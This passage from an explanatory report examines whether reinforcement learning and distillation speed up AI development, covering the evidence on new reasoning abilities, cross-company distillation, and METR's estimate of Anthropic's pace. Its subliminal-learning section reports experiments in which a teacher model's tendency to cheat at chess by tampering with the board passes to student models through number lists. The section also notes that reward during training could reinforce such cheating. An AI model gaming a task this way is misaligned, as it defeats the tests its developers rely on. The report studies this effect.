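The trained model is five times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning than the original models when both had one or a few attempts, but the original models solved more when both had many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The original models also gave fairly high probabilities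 to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already have produced them. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing abilities reliable without adding new ones, but found that distillation from a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning.

Reliability is still valuable. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. A second agent that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A laboratory might reasonably say that the second agent can do something the first could not.

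Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning sound. By that standard, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

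Lucky answers probably explain part of the original models' advantage, but not all of it. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found that, of 25 very hard problems the original model solved in one set, 24 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The original models also caught up in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

### Can training combine old skills into new ones?

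A more direct approach is to teach a model separate skills and see whether reinforcement learning can combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that it can, and regard the combination as a new skill. *OMEGA* (2025) reports much weaker results in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on the individual skills they had practised but usually failed when a problem needed two of them together. Their scores stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

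What a model has seen before reinforcement learning may explain some of this disagreement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen worked examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that knew the individual parts but had never seen them combined did not improve. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, so it is still unclear whether a model needs such examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training also improved performance on puzzles with more numbers and on solutions with a structure that the model had not practised.

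Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offered a way to reconcile the two sides. They controlled everything their small models learned. Pretraining covered arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations, and reinforcement learning then used problems from different ranges. On problems of the original length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. Solutions counted only if their steps were correct, so lucky answers cannot explain the gain.

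On this account, a model gains new ability from problems it solves sometimes but not reliably. It has little to learn from problems it already solves dependably, and the verifier has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. Many of the tests that showed no new ability used standard mathematics and programming problems, which pretraining had probably covered well.

### Why gains can be hard to see

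Later work suggests that ordinary training can add some abilities while removing others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically samples only about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is one in eight. At that rate, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

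In one experiment, training on the data 20 times instead of 5 raised the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

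They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, so some of these problems were probably very hard for the original model rather than impossible.

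Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar trade-off. Training on a mixture of problems mainly improved the model's performance on easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. In subjects where the model was already strong, this forgetting could hide the gain.

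The dispute continued into late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that reinforcement learning does not expand a model's abilities. In its test of a model with 14 billion weights, pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 solved problems out of 30, so the fall may be a single problem. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's final choice of output but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

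However, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that making the original model favour its most likely answers more strongly did not consistently reproduce the gain on competition mathematics. Changing a small number of the original model's token choices preserved more variety and gave a higher pass@256 than the fully trained model. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a few token choices, and the loss of variety may be an avoidable side effect.

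The evidence therefore suggests that standard training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, but that training aimed at the right problems can add new ones, at least by extending and combining skills the model already has. These experiments used fairly small models, so they do not establish a limit for the much larger ones at frontier laboratories.

To continue the loop, a laboratory must keep finding problems of the right difficulty. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, then measuring again as it improves, because problems once out of reach will move into that range. For problems that stay out of reach, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds guidance from a teacher before reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families, but the new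 information came from the teacher, so the model was no longer learning only from itself.

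## What does distillation pass on to the next model?

Distillation gives a laboratory a better or cheaper model, but it speeds up AI development only if that model helps build the next one. It could make AI researchers cheaper to run, or give the next round of amplification a better starting point. It could bring a large model's skills into the smaller models that staff use every day, and turn records of past research into training data. Laboratories have made some of this public, and the rest is inference. The distilled model can also inherit its teacher's faults, including some that nobody can see in the training data.

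### Cheaper AI researchers

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. We can fairly safely infer that the laboratories' own researchers use these versions too and can run more agents on the same chips.

The model in the earlier example answers each question 15 times and goes with the majority. With enough inference compute for a million calls, it can answer about 67,000 questions. A student that gives the majority answer in one call can answer a million. Suppose that preparing the data and training the student use as much compute as three million calls. The student saves 14 calls per question, so it makes up for that compute after 3,000,000 ÷ 14, or about 214,000 questions.

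| Questions | Cost of voting every time | Cost of distilling first |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.5 million calls | 3.1 million calls |
| 214,000 | 3.2 million calls | 3.2 million calls |
| 1 million | 15 million calls | 4 million calls |
| 10 million | 150 million calls | 13 million calls |

The saving gets closer to 15-fold as the number of questions grows, but a laboratory with a budget of only a million calls could not train the student.

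The example assumes that the student is as accurate as the vote and that its calls don't get longer. If each call took five times as much compute, the student would save the equivalent of only 10 calls per question and would have to answer 300,000 questions before it saved as much compute as it took to produce. The laboratory would also have to repeat the training whenever it moved to a new base model. A million answers are not 15 times as useful as 67,000 if many of them repeat one another, or if the laboratory has no spare chips to test the ideas in them.

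Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient methods cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The estimate does not show how much of the drop comes from distillation.

### A better starting point

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest documented case of one gain from distillation helping to produce another. Each search improved the network that guided the next search.

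In the voting example, distillation can cut the compute needed for the second improvement by a factor of about ten. A student that keeps the whole gain from the first round of voting reaches 99.4% with 15 votes of its own. The original model would need about 150 votes to do as well, assuming that its attempts are independent.

Frontier laboratories probably do something similar with long reasoning and reinforcement learning, but most evidence that language models can repeat the cycle comes from the small models and narrow tasks described above. Genewein and colleagues say only that reasoning models producing better training data for their successors is "plausibly already happening".

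### Large teachers and records of research

A laboratory can also train a model that is too expensive for everyday use and have it teach smaller ones. Google has done this with its Gemma models, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) cites as an example of training small models on a larger teacher's probabilities.

It is harder to establish that laboratories use unreleased models as teachers for the models they use in research. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview before customers did, so the company could have used it as a teacher when outsiders could not, but early access is not evidence that it did.

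Transcripts of agents' work could be even more useful for research, because they show which experiment an agent tried, what went wrong and what it did next. A student model could learn to make those decisions directly. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan did this on a small scale in a February 2026 paper. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, and used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

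Anthropic has much richer records, which let it match the choices in its researchers' sessions with how those sessions turned out when it tested research decisions. A laboratory could train on such material, but we can only infer whether any frontier laboratory does so with its own research. The laboratory would also need a way to tell good research from lucky research, which is much harder than checking whether a program passes its tests.

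### Making a capability cheap or extending it

When a large model teaches a small one, an existing capability takes less compute to run, but the best capability available usually doesn't improve, because the teacher already had it. To improve it, a laboratory needs a better training method or one of the sources of new information described earlier, such as a verifier or real data.

Recursive self-improvement requires models to gain new capabilities, and it goes faster if those capabilities also become cheaper to use. Suppose a laboratory makes its best AI researcher 15 times cheaper to run and changes nothing else. It can then run 15 times as many copies for the same money, but that is a one-time gain. Unless those copies find better methods, the laboratory has nothing new to distil and the speed-up ends.

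Cheap capabilities would still matter a great deal outside the laboratory. Genewein and colleagues expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity even if the best models stop improving, a process they call "cognitive industrialization". Some work would still need the best model, such as cyber-defence, where attackers can use the cheap models too.

### Distillation between companies

A company can also distil a rival's model. It usually cannot see the rival's full token probabilities, so it has to fine-tune its own model on filtered answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in the AsiaOne article, that this appeals to developers short of chips because they can use one expensive query many times.

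Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for that article and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. In an early project in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

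OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, although distillation is not illegal in itself. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, mostly about coding and tool use. Anthropic also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

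By September the alleged scale was much larger. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic named seven laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign aimed at Claude's step-by-step reasoning. Some laboratories allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, or bought transcripts from resellers. Also in September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of similar extraction. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, but told US officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

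Anthropic gives safety as one reason for its objections. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it argues that distillers copy dangerous skills, for example in biology and hacking, without building matching safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial interest in stopping them, and the attributions rest largely on its own account and traffic data.

The reasoning that Claude writes before an answer makes especially good training data, and Anthropic's defences concentrate on protecting it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) explains that one measure, "preserved thinking", makes this reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from editing the earlier part of a conversation. In October, Anthropic estimated that its new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. It called the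 evidence early, and the estimate may leave out extraction that Anthropic fails to detect.

Some of the demand for distillation has moved to Google. *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, published by The Information, cites people with direct knowledge who say Chinese developers are rushing to distil the latest Gemini models. One company's defences therefore do little to slow followers if another company offers a teacher model that is nearly as good.

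### What the three-month gap shows

The best model with openly available weights on December 3, 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared its score on an index of AI progress with those of closed models. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

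These dates show that a capability available only from a leading company can become available to anyone within months, but they don't show why. A US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The public accusations don't resolve this disagreement because, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, they report the number of exchanges and not the resulting gain in capability.

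In 2023, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that its progress would be slower (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). That suggests its leaders expected distillation to help, but it doesn't show by how much.

The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This may be because followers copy or practise the skills that public tests measure and fall further behind on everything else.

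Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. It also does not measure how well a follower could build the next model on its own. Two laboratories might both be three months behind today, even if one relied on answers from the leaders' models and the other developed its own methods. If the leaders stopped, the first would quickly run out of better teachers, while the second could carry on.

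Kimi's result is also too early to be a good test of Anthropic's new defences. Anthropic announced them on October 12 and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, so Moonshot had probably collected most of its training data before the announcement.

### Faults that travel with skills

A student can pick up its teacher's mistakes. It can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025.

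In their best-known experiment, the researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The preference passed between copies of the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's trait comes from a small change to the model, which also slightly alters the numbers it writes. Training the student to match those numbers tends to move its weights in the teacher's direction, which can give it the trait too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed addition to the model's internal activity that makes the trait more likely.

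Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it vanished when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% when it had none.

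Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all 160 million weights of a Pythia model. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's favourite animal, compared with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in points |
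|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. The experiments behind the steering-vector explanation found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between models with different starting points when the training questions cover many subjects, as they would in most real distillation.

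Tang and colleagues also found the effect in on-policy distillation, even though they filtered any mention of the animal out of the student's text. A few hundred different texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 did. When the teacher and student came from the same model, leaving animal names out of the comparison between them greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

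*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traits more complex than a harmless fondness for owls can pass between models in the same way.

| Trait | Training data | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a woman's name | Numbers | No figure | 23.5% | 95.5% |
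| Trying to cheat at chess | Numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The model could win the chess game only by tampering with it, for example by overwriting the board position. Students whose teachers had no tendency to cheat tried this in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers by itself did not cause the cheating.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed on a skill that was new to the student. They created a small neural network with random weights and taught a teacher model to predict its outputs, which took 50,000 examples. They then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and answers to general instructions, after filtering out all digits and words related to the task. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The student learned the skill only when it trained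 on the teacher's probabilities. When it trained on the text alone, it learned just the format of the answers.

These results show that such transfer is possible, but they don't show that it is common. Some of the experiments used training settings that developers would not normally choose, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test the larger, more varied data that a real laboratory would use.

If the results carry over, the risk is greatest inside a laboratory's own loop, where teacher and student often come from the same base model. It should be smaller when a company distils a rival's model into its own, or when a laboratory pretrains a successor from new random weights. A trait that transfers only partly would also fade over successive generations. If each student inherited 60% of its teacher's tendency to cheat, about 8% of the original tendency would remain after five generations. But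 cheating can raise a model's score during reinforcement learning, so each round of it might strengthen the tendency again.

Cleaning the data may not prevent this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering text by its meaning may fail to control what a student model inherits, and cites evidence that hidden traits can survive even a faithful paraphrase. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that, even without subliminal learning, training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

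Testing the teacher also has limits, because two teachers with similar preferences can pass them on to different degrees. Tang and colleagues trained two teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears, at the beginning for one teacher and at the end for the other. Both teachers ended up with about the same preference, but the second passed it on much more strongly. A laboratory therefore has to test the student directly, and it can still miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions. For example, the student that learned to answer in French never did so when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

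## How much faster is AI development because of AI?

People who discuss the speed of AI development often mix up three quantities: how much code a laboratory writes, how much work each researcher gets done, and how fast its models improve. A researcher can write ten programs in a day but wait a week for the chips to test them, and the tests may produce no useful ideas. Estimates for Anthropic, which has published the most, differ depending on which quantity they measure.

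| Quantity | Estimate for 2026, compared with earlier years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Work per researcher (uplift) | About 2.5 times, inferred from the code; 4 to 12 times, by the staff's own account | Nobody has measured it directly |
| Pace at which models improve | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 | Covers well-specified tasks, and AI is only one possible cause |

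### From code to work done

Researchers who used to spend half their time on code are estimated to get about 2.8 times as much work done when they produce eight times as much code. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note on the eightfold figure, found that this estimate hardly changes across a range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and writing.

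| How well code replaces other work (0 = not at all) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so the speed-up per hour must have been enormous to produce eight times the code. That speed-up also frees many hours for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

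The value of a line of code is a less certain part of the calculation. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Researchers also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams every dependency in a project.

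Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and by early 2026 it had reached 5.8 times. Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. Any help with the rest of a researcher's job would add to that uplift.

### What people say about their own speed

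Anthropic's staff give higher figures. The fourfold gain they reported in March 2026 was the median answer in a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could fit four hours of work into each hour without tiring. The article calls a speed-up that large very unlikely.

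By October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12. That figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers listed their tasks in advance and were allowed to use AI on a random selection of them. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

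METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but METR (2026) reports that it largely failed because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks from the trial to avoid doing them by hand, and one left out jobs that would take AI two hours and a person 20. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI helps most. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off other developers.

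| Developers | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, but METR thinks both probably understate the gain. All of these figures come from work with models much weaker than today's, so they are weak evidence of how much AI now helps at Anthropic, though better evidence of how far to trust a person's own estimate of that help.

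Part of the problem may be that the question is about speed rather than value. A researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may not have needed it. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

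Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two of the questions. METR could look at the public output of two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

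In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The 12x figure has similar faults, though it may not be absurd. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers might need an uplift of around 10x to double the pace of model progress. That estimate depends on how much labour and chips each contribute to progress.

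### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal records to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

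On November 5, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised it. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic is developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year ago, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

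The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same benchmarks. It does this much as an exam board compares pupils who sat different papers, by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together. In simplified form,

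expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (ability − difficulty))),

where s sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model 10 points above that should score 73%, one 30 points above 95%, and one 40 points above 98%. So once a benchmark is nearly saturated, a difference of three percentage points in the score can mean ten points on the index. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

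The choice of benchmarks also affects the scores. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the previous 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that this slightly shifted the scores of all the earlier models.

METR fitted a trend line to the scores, with a change in slope in October 2025. It included models that Anthropic never released, and one of the dates it had for these models was the day most employees could start using them. After the change, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously had in two. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for the uncertainty in each model's score.

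Other reasonable choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Many of these choices concern how task difficulty is distributed, which determines whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the data alone which is right.

The figure fell to 1.4 when the analysis included models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

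Anthropic's own estimates are similar. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These estimates all draw on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

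### What the redactions withhold

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR was able to list the missing subjects, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The estimates of algorithmic progress would probably help outsiders most, because they would show how much less computation Anthropic now needs to reach a given ability. A higher benchmark score doesn't show this, since it can come from better methods or more chips. Publishing all the redacted evidence might still not settle the question, because METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

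Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and there are reasons to trust it. METR had sole control of its conclusions and openly criticised the redactions, though it acknowledged that it might lose access in future as a result. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague review that person's work. But METR never tested the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

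Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

### Why the cause is harder to establish than the pace

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, with AI adding the other 0.8. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

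A series of scores shows the pace of development. To find the cause, METR would need to know how fast the same company would have moved over the same months without AI, but no such company exists. Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more of them. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's main reasons for settling on 80% are redacted.

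More chips are an obvious alternative. METR says confidently that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but a laboratory also needs chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute. He uses a formula in which

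software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles its research compute to match, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own contribution is less than half. The argument fits what METR has published, and Anthropic could probably afford the chips, since Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But Tadepalli infers that Anthropic bought the extra compute from the fact that it had an incentive to. If Anthropic did so because AI had made the chips more useful, AI was still an indirect cause of the progress that came from them.

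According to a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong page begun in 2024, AI may not have caused the change. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models show one similar speedup about a year later, which the comment suggests also came from large-scale reasoning training.

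This explains why the frontier as a whole has not sped up twice. The explanation doesn't depend on unreleased models, because the change also appears in Epoch AI's ordinary index. Epoch likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and thought reasoning models were driving it. This explanation best fits the start of the acceleration, where METR also suspects other causes. It is less clear why one late improvement in training would keep the pace high a year later, although OpenAI's faster pace lasted too.

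Another possibility is that Anthropic just started building bigger models. Claude Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class than the Opus models before it, and Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. That explanation is hard to defend because the unreleased models that followed kept improving at the faster rate. But there could have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. The acceleration would then be real, but smaller than the 1.9 estimate.

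Tuning models to benchmarks could also raise their scores without making them more useful. A constant amount of tuning would raise every model's score without changing the slope, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if Anthropic had done more and more of it since October 2025. No public evidence shows that it did. METR suggests that Anthropic tunes less than its rivals, which would count against this explanation, but that is also only a possible reading.

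METR adds that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. Several of these explanations can be partly true at once. There is still a good case that AI contributes to the current pace, because so many of Anthropic's experiments now depend on it, but the evidence for a figure as high as 80% is weak.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

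Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reasoning training cannot distort pretraining loss as a measure of progress, because the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Laboratories rarely publish their pretraining loss, but in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying he knew the release would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that.

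The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 3 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

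A fall in loss seven times as large does not mean seven times as much progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The test text is also all code from one company, and 13 models is a small sample for locating a change in slope. Cotra and colleagues left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit and discuss what further data would help interpret the trend.

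METR returned to the subject on December 5 because the Epoch index and a second capability measure, MCI, show no break matching the one in the loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that gets less out of long reasoning might predict text much better than its predecessor and still score no higher than the old trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it checked less thoroughly than its usual reports.

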